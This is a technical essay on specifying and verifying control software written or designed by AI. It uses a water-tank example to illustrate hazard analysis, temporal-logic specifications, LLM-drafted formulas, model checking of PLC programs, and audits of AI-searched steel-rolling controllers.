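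| Best role for AI | Set points | Set points, drafting code | Direct control of research machines | Advice to operators | Help with developing fixed logic | Doses within fixed limits | Restricted routes, with a backup |

Adding up the ratings would be a mistake. Emergency shutdown rates well on half the criteria, but an AI-designed controller offers no gain there, and there is no backup if it fails.

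Grid switching is harder to judge. Operators can relieve an overloaded line by opening and closing circuit breakers elsewhere, which reroutes the power. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, point out that this is cheap because the breakers already exist, but each change can affect the whole network. They distinguish switching between steady states from switching just after a disturbance, when the aim is to keep the grid stable. Between steady states, there may be time to simulate a proposed change and show it to an operator. After a disturbance, there may not be time, and cutting the power isn't a safe state because the controller is supposed to prevent blackouts.

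Zetto and colleagues' best agent, which searched ahead in a simulator before acting, survived 98.43% of the steps on average, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing. If failed runs ended halfway through on average, about 3% of runs failed. The simulated power grid had only 14 substations, while real networks can have thousands of nodes. The gain from learning is also uncertain, because rule-based expert systems, some combined with brute-force search, have reached the top three in several competitions on such grids.

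A fusion plasma controller has almost no time to recover from an error, but on a research machine a failure mainly threatens the equipment, and coordinating many magnetic coils with hand-designed rules is laborious. An insulin pump can stop, but it can't remove insulin already delivered, and a long interruption is also dangerous. Commercial pumps already use PID and MPC, which are strong alternatives to a learned controller. No conventional controller can interpret a busy street, so road driving is one of the tasks where AI offers the largest gains, although driving meets the fewest safety criteria.

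### Tasks simple enough to verify

A task simple enough to verify may also be simple enough to control without AI, and this is usually true of a single loop with a good model. The tank's one-line rule is easy to verify and works well. MPC performed best in four of Schulte and colleagues' five cases, and Gu and colleagues' hybrid ended up as a PID controller with two constants.

It is weaker where the safety limit is simple but the control problem is complicated. Choosing the cheapest set points for the tank could involve electricity prices, weather and demand in hundreds of streets, but the proof that the level stays below 2.42 m does not depend on any of these. Finding a solution can also be much harder than checking it, as with certificates. A grid operator with 203 possible switching actions has more than 8 million sequences of three to choose from, but can simulate any one of them before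 using it.

Model predictive control (MPC) can work within the same safety limits as a learned controller, so a company still has to compare the two. The learned controller is most likely to outperform MPC where the errors in MPC's model are large and predictable, or where MPC can't compute its answer in time.

The objection is weaker for AI-written programs, because a language model can write the conventional controller. The company then saves engineering time if checking the program takes less work than writing it by hand.

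## Specifying what the controller must and must not do

Engineers can prove a controller correct only against a specification. If the specification is faulty, a human or AI programmer who follows it perfectly will reproduce its faults. Faulty specifications are a common cause of control system failures. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) analyses 34 incidents involving control systems. Inadequate specification was the primary cause in 44% of them, compared with 15% for design and implementation, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, although HSE considers its lessons still valid.

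### From harm to constraints

A hazard analysis is a systematic way to find out what a specification has to contain. One widely known method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), described in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). Analysts start with losses, which are outcomes that the people involved refuse to accept. For the water company, these might be flooded property and homes without water.

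Analysts then name the hazards, which are states of the plant that would lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. A hazard has to be something the designers can control, so heavy demand doesn't count. A water level above 2.8 m does, and so does one below 1.0 m if the company needs that much water to maintain pressure in its pipes. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint on the plant.

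To turn these into constraints on the controller, analysts go through its commands and ask how each could cause a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways: the command is missing, it comes in the wrong circumstances, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or not long enough. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives matching templates for the requirements, such as "shall provide" a command within a set number of seconds of some event. Applied to the command that opens the tank's valve, the method gives:

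| Problem | Unsafe behaviour | Constraint on the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The valve stays closed while the level is below 1.0 m | Open the valve when the level is below 1.0 m |
| Wrong circumstances | The valve opens when the level is above 2.78 m | Never open the valve above 2.78 m |
| Wrong time | The valve opens more than X seconds after a reading below 1.0 m | Open the valve within X seconds of such a reading |
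| Wrong duration | The valve closes before the level is back at 1.0 m | Keep the valve open until the level reaches 1.0 m |

Analysts can leave a number such as X unspecified until they have done the physics calculations. They list an unsafe command even if a safeguard should catch it, so the second row stays in the table despite the float switch.

The last step is to ask why the controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might have no effect. In one of Leveson and Thomas's examples, an automatic brake fails to engage after landing because the wheels slide on a wet runway and the wheel-speed data suggest the aircraft is still in the air. At the tank, the level sensor could stick, the cable to the valve could break, or the supply pipe could run dry. For each cause, engineers either add a requirement or record an assumption that it won't happen. These assumptions help define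 the operating range. For the tank, they include demand between 0 and 0.01 m per second, an accurate sensor, a valve that moves within one cycle, and a full supply.

### "Always" and "eventually"

Plain sentences about time are easy to misread, so engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, which adds operators like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A version called signal temporal logic also handles measured quantities and time limits. The tank's safety property is

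always (h ≤ 2.8).

A specification might require that the water level in a tank never pass 2.8 m. A single run in which the level passes 2.8 m shows that the controller violates this requirement. But a controller that keeps the inlet valve permanently closed satisfies it, because no water enters and the level can only fall. At full demand, a tank at 2.0 m would then be empty after 200 seconds. Real specifications can have the same gap. The 11 properties that *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) lists for a steel-rolling controller include no progress property, so a controller that stalls can still pass.

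The tank therefore needs a progress property as well:

always (if h < 1.0, then eventually, within 120 seconds, h ≥ 1.0).

Without the time limit, no test could disprove this property, because the tank might still fill later.

Engineers should check that the plant can meet the limit. A fully open valve adds 0.02 m per second and maximum demand removes 0.01 m, so the level rises by 0.01 m per second. An empty tank therefore takes 100 seconds to reach 1.0 m. That leaves 20 seconds to spare, which is the value of X in the table. The on-off rule with a set point of 2.0 m satisfies both properties. A valve left half open satisfies neither, because the level stays constant at maximum demand and eventually passes 2.8 m with no demand.

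A controller can satisfy both properties and still not do what the company wants. It could close the valve at 1.0 m, let full demand drain the tank to 0.4 m in 60 seconds, refill it in another 60, and repeat. Every dip ends within 120 seconds, so this controller passes, although the level is below 1.0 m almost all the time. A third property rules this out by requiring that the level never fall below 1.0 m once it has reached it.

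### A requirement that no controller can meet

All these calculations assume that the inlet can deliver 0.02 m per second. If the supply main bursts, opening the valve adds no water, and no controller can refill the tank. If a loss of pressure cuts the supply by just 9%, the requirement is also impossible to meet, because the inlet must add at least 0.0183 m per second to bring an empty tank to 1.0 m in 120 seconds against full demand.

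A verification tool can't reveal this if the supply is constant in its plant model. STPA at least prompts analysts to look for it, because Leveson and Thomas include missing or inadequate process inputs, such as low hydraulic pressure, among the causes to consider.

Once engineers know of the problem, they can make the supply an explicit condition:

if the inlet can always add at least 0.0184 m per second, then the progress property holds.

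The company can now meet the requirement, but when the supply fails, the formula is true whatever the controller does. That case needs its own requirement, such as an alarm within 10 seconds. The 2.8 m limit doesn't need the condition, because a failed supply can't cause an overflow. A worse problem arises if someone mistypes the condition as 0.184 instead of 0.0184, because the condition is then never true and every controller passes.

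### Translation by language models

Language models can draft these formulas from plain requirements. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models two worked examples and then 15 requirements from seven software specification documents. They asked each model to define the basic statements, combine them into a formula, and explain which phrase had become which part. Each model made five attempts per requirement, and the researchers checked all 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2.

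The most common error was to leave out part of the requirement. In 23 cases, the formula could be true even though the system had broken the requirement. For example, one document permitted manual override except under two named conditions. GPT 5-mini produced a formula meaning that override is permitted if neither condition holds, which does not forbid override when one of them does. Across all six models, only 17% of first attempts at this requirement were correct. The equivalent mistake at the tank would be to turn "never open the valve above 2.78 m" into "if the level is at most 2.78 m, the valve may open". A controller that also opens the valve at 2.79 m satisfies the second version.

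Formulas with the wrong meaning are hard to catch because they can still be grammatically valid. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the temporal logic that language models write is grammatically valid, but that a verification tool can report no violation for an unsafe plan when it checks the plan against a formula with the wrong meaning. Proving that the translation from plain language to logic is correct remains an open problem. Most translation research also works with yes-or-no statements and leaves out physical units and numerical thresholds, as *ReasonSTL* (2026) notes, but the tank's requirements are largely stated in metres and seconds.

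### The UCLouvain study

In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*, Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025) used a language model only to write the specification and used conventional software to design the controller. They worked on reach-avoid tasks, in which a system must reach a target in finite time and avoid a set of forbidden states on the way. Refilling the tank is such a task, where the target is a level from 1.0 to 2.8 m and anything higher is forbidden. The standard definition sets no deadline and stops applying once the system reaches the target, so by itself it would allow the tank to overflow after the level reaches 1.0 m.

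In one study, a simulated vehicle that steers like a bicycle has to cross a space with obstacles. A program called Dionysos divides the possible positions and headings into a grid of cells. It works out every cell that each command could lead to, then searches for commands that are certain to bring the vehicle to the target without touching an obstacle. If the grid accounts for everything the vehicle could do, the resulting controller is also correct in the original, continuous model.

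Dionysos needs the boundaries, start, target and obstacles as a few lines of code. A "code agent" based on GPT-4o wrote this code from a plain English description. A "checker agent", also GPT-4o, compared the code with the description and reported mismatches, such as an obstacle that ended at 6.5 instead of 6.0. If the code was still wrong after two attempts, the system stopped and notified the user.

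The researchers described 20 environments and paraphrased each description three times, which gave 60 statements.

| Method | Correct results (of 60 statements) | Environments solved from at least one wording (of 20) | Environments solved from all three wordings (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model plans the route itself | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Code agent and Dionysos | 34 | 14 | 9 |
| Code agent, checker agent and Dionysos | 39 | 16 | 10 |

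The study's headline success rate rose from 20% to 80%, but it counts an environment as solved if any of the three wordings worked. A user normally types only one, so the share of correct statements, which rose from 12% to 65%, is a better guide. Most of the gain came from having Dionysos do the planning. The checker added only five correct results, but it also blocked most of the remaining faulty code, which would otherwise have gone into use.

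A few faulty specifications still passed the checker. All 60 statements led to grammatically valid code, and every error came from misreading the description. If the misreading puts obstacles in the wrong places, Dionysos designs a controller that provably avoids the misplaced obstacles. Bayat and colleagues limited the exchange to two attempts because in longer ones the code agent sometimes produced wrong code that looked valid enough to pass the checker.

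Stronger models have since replaced the ones used in both translation studies, so error rates are probably lower now. A company using a newer model still has to find the remaining errors, which will be errors of meaning.

### Detecting the wrong intention

A specification can be precise and achievable and still be wrong, like the one that lets the tank's level swing between 0.4 m and 1.0 m. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct, because there is nothing else to compare it with. But the people who know what the tank is for may not be able to read temporal logic.

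The evidence for relying on expert review to catch faulty specifications is discouraging. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether given formulas would guarantee victory in a simple game of capture the flag. They were right 45% of the time, whereas approving every formula would have scored about 50%, because half were valid. Participants tended to approve faulty specifications, and rewriting the formulas in English made no significant difference. Those familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better but were especially prone to overconfidence. However, only 13 participants counted as familiar, and control engineers might well do better when reviewing a plant they have worked on for years.

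Experts can also miss that a trivial solution satisfies a specification. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required the result to contain only elements that appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". But an empty result always satisfies it, just as a closed valve satisfies the 2.8 m limit. An automated check exposed the gap by replacing correct outputs with wrong ones and counting how many the specification rejected.

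Counterexamples are easier to review. When a verification tool finds that a program violates a property, it returns a specific run, and an engineer can judge whether that run is acceptable. In *ESBMC-PLC* (2026), such a run violated an engineer's first attempt at a property for a stairwell light, because a timer kept the light on after the motion sensor had switched off. The property was at fault, and it was better to ask how long the light can stay on after the last movement.

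However, a tool returns a counterexample only if the program violates the property. It returns none for a program that keeps the valve closed when checked against the 2.8 m limit, or for a mistake that the program and the property share. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a PLC program that could not finish its job but passed its checks, because the properties contained the same misreading of the sensor feedback as the program.

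*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing candidate formulas with one another. Its program finds a run on which two candidates disagree, asks a person to accept or reject it, and discards every formula that conflicts with the answer. At the tank, a run that swings between 0.4 m and 1.0 m would distinguish "reach 1.0 m" from "reach 1.0 m and stay there", and a manager could reject it without seeing either formula. In tests, the method found all 36 target formulas, with fewer than seven questions on average after ten initial examples. But a program with access to the correct formula gave the answers, and a tired manager would get some wrong. The logic also cannot express metres or seconds, so it would need extending for the tank.

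To test a formula independently, people decide before seeing it which runs it must accept and which it must reject. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) points out that tests based on the code could treat its bugs as correct behaviour, so people should work from the requirement instead. For the tank, a steady level of 2.0 m should pass, while an overflow, a drained tank with a closed valve, and the swing down to 0.4 m should all fail. These tests would expose each of the incomplete specifications above. They would also expose the mistyped supply figure, because the formula containing it accepts the drained tank.

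Lahiri reports a trial in which 15 professional developers approved or rejected tests suggested by an AI system. The share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The tasks were short programming exercises, so the figures may not apply to control software. If the same language model drafts both the formula and the tests, both may also contain the same misinterpretation of the requirement.

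For most plants, example runs are a better use of an operator's time than formulas, because an operator can picture a tank that keeps draining to 0.4 m. But tests cover only what somebody has thought of. The tests above all assume a working supply, so none would show that the progress property can't be met without one. Someone still has to ask during the hazard analysis what happens when the inlet pipe runs dry.

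## Control programs written by language models

Once engineers have a specification, the usual procedure is for a language model to write the control program and conventional software to check it. A compiler translates the program, and a model checker searches for a run that breaks the specification. If the checker finds one, the language model receives that run and repairs the program. These steps repeat until the checker finds no more faults or the budget runs out.

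### Generation and compilation

The standard IEC 61131-3 defines the languages for programming PLCs. Ladder Diagram represents a program as a relay circuit. Structured Text looks like ordinary code, and most research on AI-written PLC programs uses it.

Suppose the water company wants the tank's valve to switch less often, and a language model writes this:

```
IF level < 2.0 THEN valve := TRUE; END_IF;
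IF level > 2.79 THEN valve := FALSE; END_IF;
```

The valve opens when the level falls below 2.0 m and closes when the level rises above 2.79 m. Between these two thresholds, the valve stays in its last position.

The compiler checks grammar and data types. It would reject a misspelled variable name but not an incorrect number of the right type. It can also reject a correct program, because compilers accept different dialects. Kim and colleagues found that MATIEC, an open-source PLC compiler, rejected 31 of their own 100 reference programs, all because of how the programs converted or mixed number types.

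### Bounded model checking and SMT solving

Testing tries a sample of a program's possible runs, while bounded model checking covers all of them up to a set number of scans, or PLC cycles. The checker builds one large formula that contains a copy of the program for each scan, linked so that each copy starts where the last one ended. The formula also includes the condition that the specification fails at some point in the run.

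A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is software that takes a logical formula containing numbers and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. In the tank example, the unknown values are the demand in each second, and the level starts at 1.99 m.

- With a bound of 20 scans, the solver finds no solution, because the level can rise by at most 0.40 m.
- With a bound of 41 scans, it finds one. If nobody draws any water, the reading is exactly 2.79 m at the start of the last scan, so the valve stays open and the level ends at 2.81 m.

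The first result shows only that nothing goes wrong in 20 seconds, while the second is a counterexample. A PLC program repeats its scan cycle indefinitely, so a bounded search cannot cover every scan. The tool in *ESBMC-PLC* therefore reports "unknown" when such a search finds no violation.

A method called k-induction can prove that a property holds on every future scan. It first checks that the property holds for the first k scans. A solver then checks whether k consecutive scans that satisfy the property, starting from any state, can be followed by one that violates it. If the first check passes and no such violation is possible, the property always holds. Once the language model lowers the closing level to 2.78 m, k = 1 is enough for the tank, because one second of filling from 2.78 m or below can't raise the level above 2.80 m.

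K-induction can fail to prove a correct program because it considers any state at all, including states the program never reaches. One test program in *ESBMC-PLC* has two counters that count the same pulses and should switch on their outputs together. The counts are always equal, but the induction also considers a state where one counter is ahead, and from there the next pulse breaks the property. The tool found every fault the researchers planted in such programs, but it couldn't prove any of the correct versions. PLCverif, a verification tool developed at CERN, proved all of them when it used the model checker NuSMV, which works out the states a program can reach.

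### Repair from a counterexample

The counterexample shows that the valve was open at 2.79 m, which is much more useful to the language model than a message that the check failed. The model can then lower the closing level. But the loop doesn't check the property itself, and if the property is wrong, repair makes the program worse.

*ESBMC-PLC+* (June 2026), an earlier paper on the same tool, describes a short program that runs motor A for a set time, then stops it and starts motor B. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, who developed the tool, checked whether the motors never run together and whether motor B never runs while motor A is off. The checker proved the first property and found a two-scan run that violates the second. The developers call the violation a real safety defect.

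But the two properties together forbid motor B from ever running. The counterexample is the handover the program was written to perform. The extra condition the researchers suggest as a fix only restricts when motor A starts, so motor B would still end up running alone. A language model told to continue until both properties pass would have to produce a program in which motor B never starts.

### LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC and Spec2Control

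LLM4PLC (2024) was an early system that used a language model to write control programs. With guidance from a user, it ran the generated Structured Text through a grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker, and returned the errors for repair (Anjum, Arshad and colleagues, 2025, *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models*). On a real manufacturing testbed, the share of programs that passed rose from 47% to 72%.

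Agents4PLC uses several language model agents to retrieve reference material, rank several plans, and then write, debug and repair the code. Kim and colleagues rebuilt LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC for their own tests. In the rebuilt LLM4PLC, the model checker examines a separate model that the language model writes from its plan, so the plan can pass the check even if the final code does something else. The model checker in the rebuilt Agents4PLC examines a translation of the code itself.

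Spec2Control (2026) turns plain-language requirements into control logic, using retrieved documents and code examples. According to Kim and colleagues' comparison of published evaluations, its developers partly checked the syntax and the dependencies between operations, but did not report running the programs. Of the five earlier systems in that comparison, only LLM4PLC was tested, and only partly, on whether the equipment completed its task.

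### ESBMC-PLC

The ESBMC-PLC tools check programs but don't write them. They translate a PLC program into a form that ESBMC, a general-purpose model checker, can read. If the translator misreads a contact or drops a timer, ESBMC verifies a different program from the one in the PLC, and the result doesn't show the error. An early version ignored timers, so in its translation of a traffic-light program the orange light was always off, and every property of the lights held trivially.

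The October 2026 version rejects most programs it can't translate exactly. It can also use an SMT solver to compare one scan of its translation with one scan of the C code that MATIEC produces from the same program. To check that the comparison can detect a difference, the researchers repeat it with one output flipped.

The researchers ran the tool on 241 benchmark programs written as ladder diagrams. It proved 127 safe, found violations in 90 and refused 17. It also reported the other seven as safe, but a second check found that those results depended on a number overflowing. None of its verdicts contradicted the expected answers, although the researchers had written 217 of the programs themselves and had corrected one expected answer after an earlier run. The tool accepted only 115 of 413 ladder programs from public GitHub projects. Of those 115, it could compare 104 with MATIEC's version,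 and all 104 matched.

Some faults are hard to spot by reading the code. In a stairwell-light program that ships with a commercial PLC board, the push buttons can never turn the light on. When someone presses a button, one instruction stores "on" and the next clears it within the same scan.

AI-written programs are usually in Structured Text, for which the evidence is thinner. The June version handles Structured Text by checking the C code that MATIEC produces, but the researchers tested this only on the two-motor program. In October they checked MATIEC's C code for the ladder benchmarks. ESBMC found 82 of the 83 violations it had found in the ladder versions, but it proved only 2 of the 128 programs it had previously reported as safe. MATIEC gives each variable a hidden flag that can freeze its value, and the induction includes states where the flag is on. After the researchers specified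 that the flags are always off and added a similar fact about counters and edge detectors, ESBMC proved 117 more. Neither paper tests AI-written code.

### PLCWorld

Kim and colleagues built PLCWorld (October 2026) to test whether AI-written programs perform their intended tasks. It connects a Structured Text program to a simulated machine. After each scan, the simulated devices respond to the program's outputs, and their new state determines the next sensor readings.

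The main example is an AI-written program that closes a gripper on a lift, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. In one benchmark task, the gripper takes between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds to close, so a wait of 0.15 seconds would work on some runs, but on others the lift would rise without the workpiece. The commands are in the right order, so neither the compiler nor a quick reading of the code reveals the problem. The program should instead wait for the sensor that confirms the grip.

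The researchers based 100 tasks on control patterns from 2,201 industrial files, and four practitioners reviewed them. Easy tasks involve one basic function, such as picking up a product. Medium tasks combine several functions in one job. Hard tasks coordinate independent jobs that share equipment, such as assembly, inspection and rework on one rotating table. Most tasks run under several conditions, such as faster or slower devices, for a total of 473 task-condition pairs.

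Six language models each wrote three programs per task. The researchers also adapted four workflows that generate and check programs, and ran each once per task with GPT-5.5. In the table, a safety violation means the program broke one of the task's safety rules, whether or not it completed the task.

| Model or workflow | Success, easy cases | Success, hard cases | Success, all cases | Safety violations, among cases that ran |
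|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 25% | 63% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 14% | 61% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 19% | 53% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81% | 3% | 49% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 75% | 1% | 38% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 0% | 2% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5, the single run used to compare workflows | 80% | 27% | 61% | 19% |
| AutoPLC | 89% | 26% | 63% | 16% |
| LLM4PLC | 81% | 17% | 58% | 19% |
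| SemaPLC | 82% | 11% | 55% | 19% |
| Agents4PLC | 78% | 12% | 53% | 18% |

Used directly, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96% of easy cases and 24.51% of hard ones. Sharing equipment may not be the only reason for the drop, because hard tasks also have many more signals. An easy task has eight or nine on average, while a hard one has 58 or 128, depending on its type. Slowness explains little of the drop, since doubling the time allowed to finish raised GPT-5.5's overall success rate by only 1.3 percentage points.

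GPT-5.5's program completed the task but broke a safety rule along the way in 16 of its 1,419 cases.

The workflows did not consistently improve results, even though all of them used more computation. AutoPLC scored two points above the comparison run, well within the margin of error, and the other three scored lower. But model checking rarely finished. Agents4PLC's checks ran out of time on 69 of the 100 tasks, and LLM4PLC's checker accepted only one plan. For the 11 tasks where Agents4PLC verified its properties, the programs succeeded in 37 of 40 cases, with no safety violations. Those tasks were probably easier, so verification may not explain the result. Still, the overall scores provide little evidence about programs that have passed a complete check.

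The models also had to answer in a single turn, without tools, a simulator or a chance to revise, and stronger models are now available. An AI agent that could run its program and see the gripper miss the workpiece would probably fix many of these faults. However, Kim and colleagues have not compared their simulated machines with measurements from real ones. The simulation also leaves out contact forces and deformation, so a program that succeeds in PLCWorld could still drop a slippery part on a real machine.

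### One sensor, misread twice

All three failures among those 40 verified cases came from one Agents4PLC program, which was meant to release a workpiece from a gripper onto a receiver. The sensor signal X22 turns on once the receiver has the workpiece, but the program treated it as a sign that the receiver was ready and waited for it before opening the gripper. X22 could turn on only after the gripper opened, so the workpiece stayed in the gripper for all 1,600 scans under each of the three conditions.

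The checks didn't catch this because the properties contained the same mistake. Agents4PLC had a language model write the properties from the task description, without seeing the code. One property allowed the program to open the gripper only while X22 was on, so the faulty program passed, and the loop would have sent a correct one back for repair.

GPT-5.5 wrote the code and the properties from the same description and misread the same sentence both times, so hiding the code from it while it wrote the properties was not enough to catch the error. An engineer could have caught it by writing down one acceptable run in advance, in which the gripper opens and then X22 turns on.

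The checker also had no model of the plant. It let every input take any value in any scan, so X22 could turn on while the gripper was still closed, and the program appeared able to finish. This is a cautious way to check safety properties because it covers every reading that could occur, but it can miss a stuck program because it also allows readings that would let the program continue but that the plant would never produce. To find the circular wait, the checker would have needed both a progress property and a plant model in which X22 turns on only after the gripper releases.

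### Evolutionary program search

Language models can also find control programs by trial and error. FunSearch found new mathematical constructions by using a language model to evolve programs. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a simulated lunar lander. A language model writes ten control programs, and the simulator scores each one over ten landings. The language model then receives some of the better programs and writes new variants, which replace weaker programs. After many rounds, the method returns the best program.

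Programs succeeded more often when the prompts described how earlier ones had failed. With about 45 calls to GPT-4o, these prompts led to a 40% success rate, compared with 22% for FunSearch's simpler prompts, which only show the model a series of worse and better programs. With 200 calls, the more detailed prompts produced a 59-line program that succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 60% for a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The neural network had the higher average reward, 214 against 144. If the researchers measured the success rates over ten landings, as they did the average rewards, the difference between 70% and 60% is a single landing.

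Language models are better at designing a controller's structure than at choosing its numbers. The tank program, for example, had the right structure but one wrong number, 2.79. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) address this with a system that replaces every number in a generated program with an adjustable parameter. A conventional optimiser then tunes the parameters in simulation before the system scores the program. With a small language model, this tuning raised the reward on all five simulated tasks. For example, the reward rose from 575 to 755 for catching a ball in a cup and from 62 to 181 for a walking robot.

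Tuning doesn't make a program safe. An optimiser rewarded for stored water would raise the tank's closing level as far as its simulated runs allowed. If customers drew at least 0.005 m of water per second in all of those runs, it could set the level at 2.785 m, and the tank would overflow on the first night without demand.

### The steel-rolling study

*From Language Models to Control Policies* combines program search with formal proof to control hot rolling, in which a mill squeezes a heated steel slab between rollers in several passes until it reaches a target thickness. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much to reduce the thickness, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The finished steel also needs the right temperature and grain size. All the tests took place in a physics simulator.

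In each round of the search, the language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro in 49 of the 52 runs) proposed three strategies, selected one and wrote it as a Python program. The simulator ran the program on eight jobs and returned detailed results, including which parts of the reward were low. The 52 runs took 730 rounds. Half the runs found their best program by the fourth round, and only one run found the best program overall. For a fixed total number of rounds, several runs of 10 to 20 rounds each did about as well as any other split.

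The researchers compared the best program with a simple hand-written controller that follows three rules. The first four rows of the table cover 81 jobs similar to those in the search, and the last covers 42 jobs that were deliberately different.

| Measure | Hand-written controller | Best AI-written program |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 46.7 | 60.9 |
| Average temperature error | 38.8 K | 7.7 K |
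| Average grain-size error | 7.8 μm | 6.3 μm |
| Force or torque violations | 4 | 13 |
| Unfamiliar jobs completed | 40 of 42 | 37 of 42 |

The hand-written controller was deliberately basic and doesn't control grain size, so the better reward doesn't show that the language model can write a better controller than a good engineer.

Of the 13 violations, two were of the mill's force limit and eleven were of its torque limit. The hand-written controller exceeded the force limit three times and the torque limit once. A violation only reduces the program's reward, so a search for the highest reward can select a program that violates the limits if it gains more reward elsewhere. The formal checks couldn't reveal the violations because they restrict the program's commands, not the force and torque that those commands produce in the mill.

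### The audit of 174 programs

The researchers then audited 174 programs. Eighteen came from the run that had found the best program, and 156 came from a separate series of 15 shorter searches. The audit combined automatic code inspection, proofs with the SMT solver Z3, and tests on 207 inputs for properties that Z3 couldn't handle. It took a median of 0.05 seconds per program.

Z3 proved that none of the 174 programs ever reduces the slab below its target thickness, exceeds the limit on reduction per pass, or requests a negative reduction. The proofs hold for a fixed range of inputs, including target thicknesses from 5 to 15 mm. These properties are easy to satisfy because the simulator gives each program a list of permitted reductions that already respects all three limits. Any program that picks from the list satisfies them, even if its strategy is poor.

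### The stall at 5.400015 mm

The best program satisfied all three safety properties but failed to finish 5 of the 42 unfamiliar jobs. The researchers traced one of these failures, which occurred on a job that required rolling a slab from 100 mm to 2 mm.

After several passes, the slab was 5.400015 mm thick, with 3.400015 mm still to remove. The permitted reductions come in steps of 0.1 mm, so the largest one available was 3.4 mm. The program has a finishing rule that removes all the remaining excess if a single permitted pass can do it. The program did not apply the rule here because a 3.4 mm pass would have left 0.000015 mm to remove.

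The program then used its rule for ordinary passes, which calculates a reduction from the grain size, and requested a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the slab's thickness did not change. The program read the same thickness and made the same request on each following pass until the job reached its limit of 25 passes.

The audit includes no property requiring the program to make progress. The researchers give one that would have exposed the fault: if at least 1 mm remains to be removed and a 1 mm reduction is permitted, the program must reduce the slab by at least 1 mm. The proofs did not cover targets as thin as 2 mm, but the property would also have been useful within the range they covered. With a target of 5 mm, the program requests a reduction of 2.0 mm for a 7.00 mm slab but only 0.7 mm for a 7.05 mm slab, and the simulator would again ignore the 0.7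 mm request.

Because the program is readable code, the researchers could trace the failure to a single comparison, which an engineer could correct in one line. They also found a branch labelled "conservative" that can never run, because an earlier line always returns first. Someone skimming the code might well mistake that branch for a safeguard.

The researchers recommend keeping a few programs that complement one another instead of just one. Before each job, the mill would simulate all of them and use the one with the best result. A group of four from the best run completed 41 of the 42 unfamiliar jobs, and a group of four from the shorter searches completed all 42. This works for rolling because there is time to simulate a job in advance, but an inaccurate simulator could lead the mill to use the wrong program.

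### The checker's own bug

One property in the audit requires a thicker slab to get at least as large a reduction as a thinner one. The best program violates this property because it gives a 7.05 mm slab a smaller reduction than a 7.00 mm slab. An earlier version of the audit tool had reported the property as proved for 63 programs, including this one.

The fault was in the code that translated Python into formulas for Z3. When the translator couldn't handle an assignment, it kept the variable's previous value. In the best program, the reduction starts at 0 and a helper function sets it later. The translator skipped that later assignment, so the formulas described a program that always requests a reduction of 0. The property is true of that program, and Z3's reasoning was correct.

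The researchers changed the translator to treat such values as unknown. Z3 could then no longer decide the property for any of the 174 programs, so the audit had to rely on its 207 test inputs. These exposed violations in 13 programs but missed the violation in the best program. A second property had passed for all 174 programs because its formula compared an expression with itself. After the correction, Z3 proved the property for 98 of them. Other bugs caused false alarms for 22 sound programs.

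False proofs are harder to notice than false alarms, which someone tends to investigate. The researchers found these bugs only when they ran the audit on the whole collection, and they have since added tests for the translator. Running the audit tool on a deliberately faulty program, like the one with the flipped output in ESBMC-PLC, could have revealed the first bug sooner, because if the tool "proves" a property for a program known to violate it, the error must be in the tool.

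## Proving properties of neural controllers

The developers of the steel-rolling program could trace its stall to a single comparison in the code. A neural network instead consists of numbers produced by training, and reading them reveals little about what the network will do. But the numbers define a formula, and engineers can prove properties of that formula without knowing how training arrived at it.

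A network is built from neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Two such neurons are enough to control the water tank:

u(h) = ReLU(5(2.6 − h)) − ReLU(5(2.6 − h) − 1)

When the level h is below 2.4 m, both neurons are active and their difference is exactly 1, so the valve is fully open. From 2.4 m to 2.6 m the second neuron outputs 0, and the opening falls steadily from 1 to 0. At 2.6 m and above, both neurons output 0 and the valve is closed.

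### The network alone and the closed loop

*Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes static properties from feedback-loop properties. A static property concerns only the network's input and output. It holds if every input in a set X gives an output in a set Y, for example if the tank's valve is closed at every level from 2.6 m to 3 m. A feedback-loop property concerns how the controller and the plant behave as they act on each other, for example that the level never exceeds 2.8 m.

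Proving the static property does not prove that the tank is safe. If the inlet added 0.5 m a second, the network would still close the valve at 2.6 m, but with no demand the level would rise from 2.4 m to 2.9 m in one second.

### A proof for the tank

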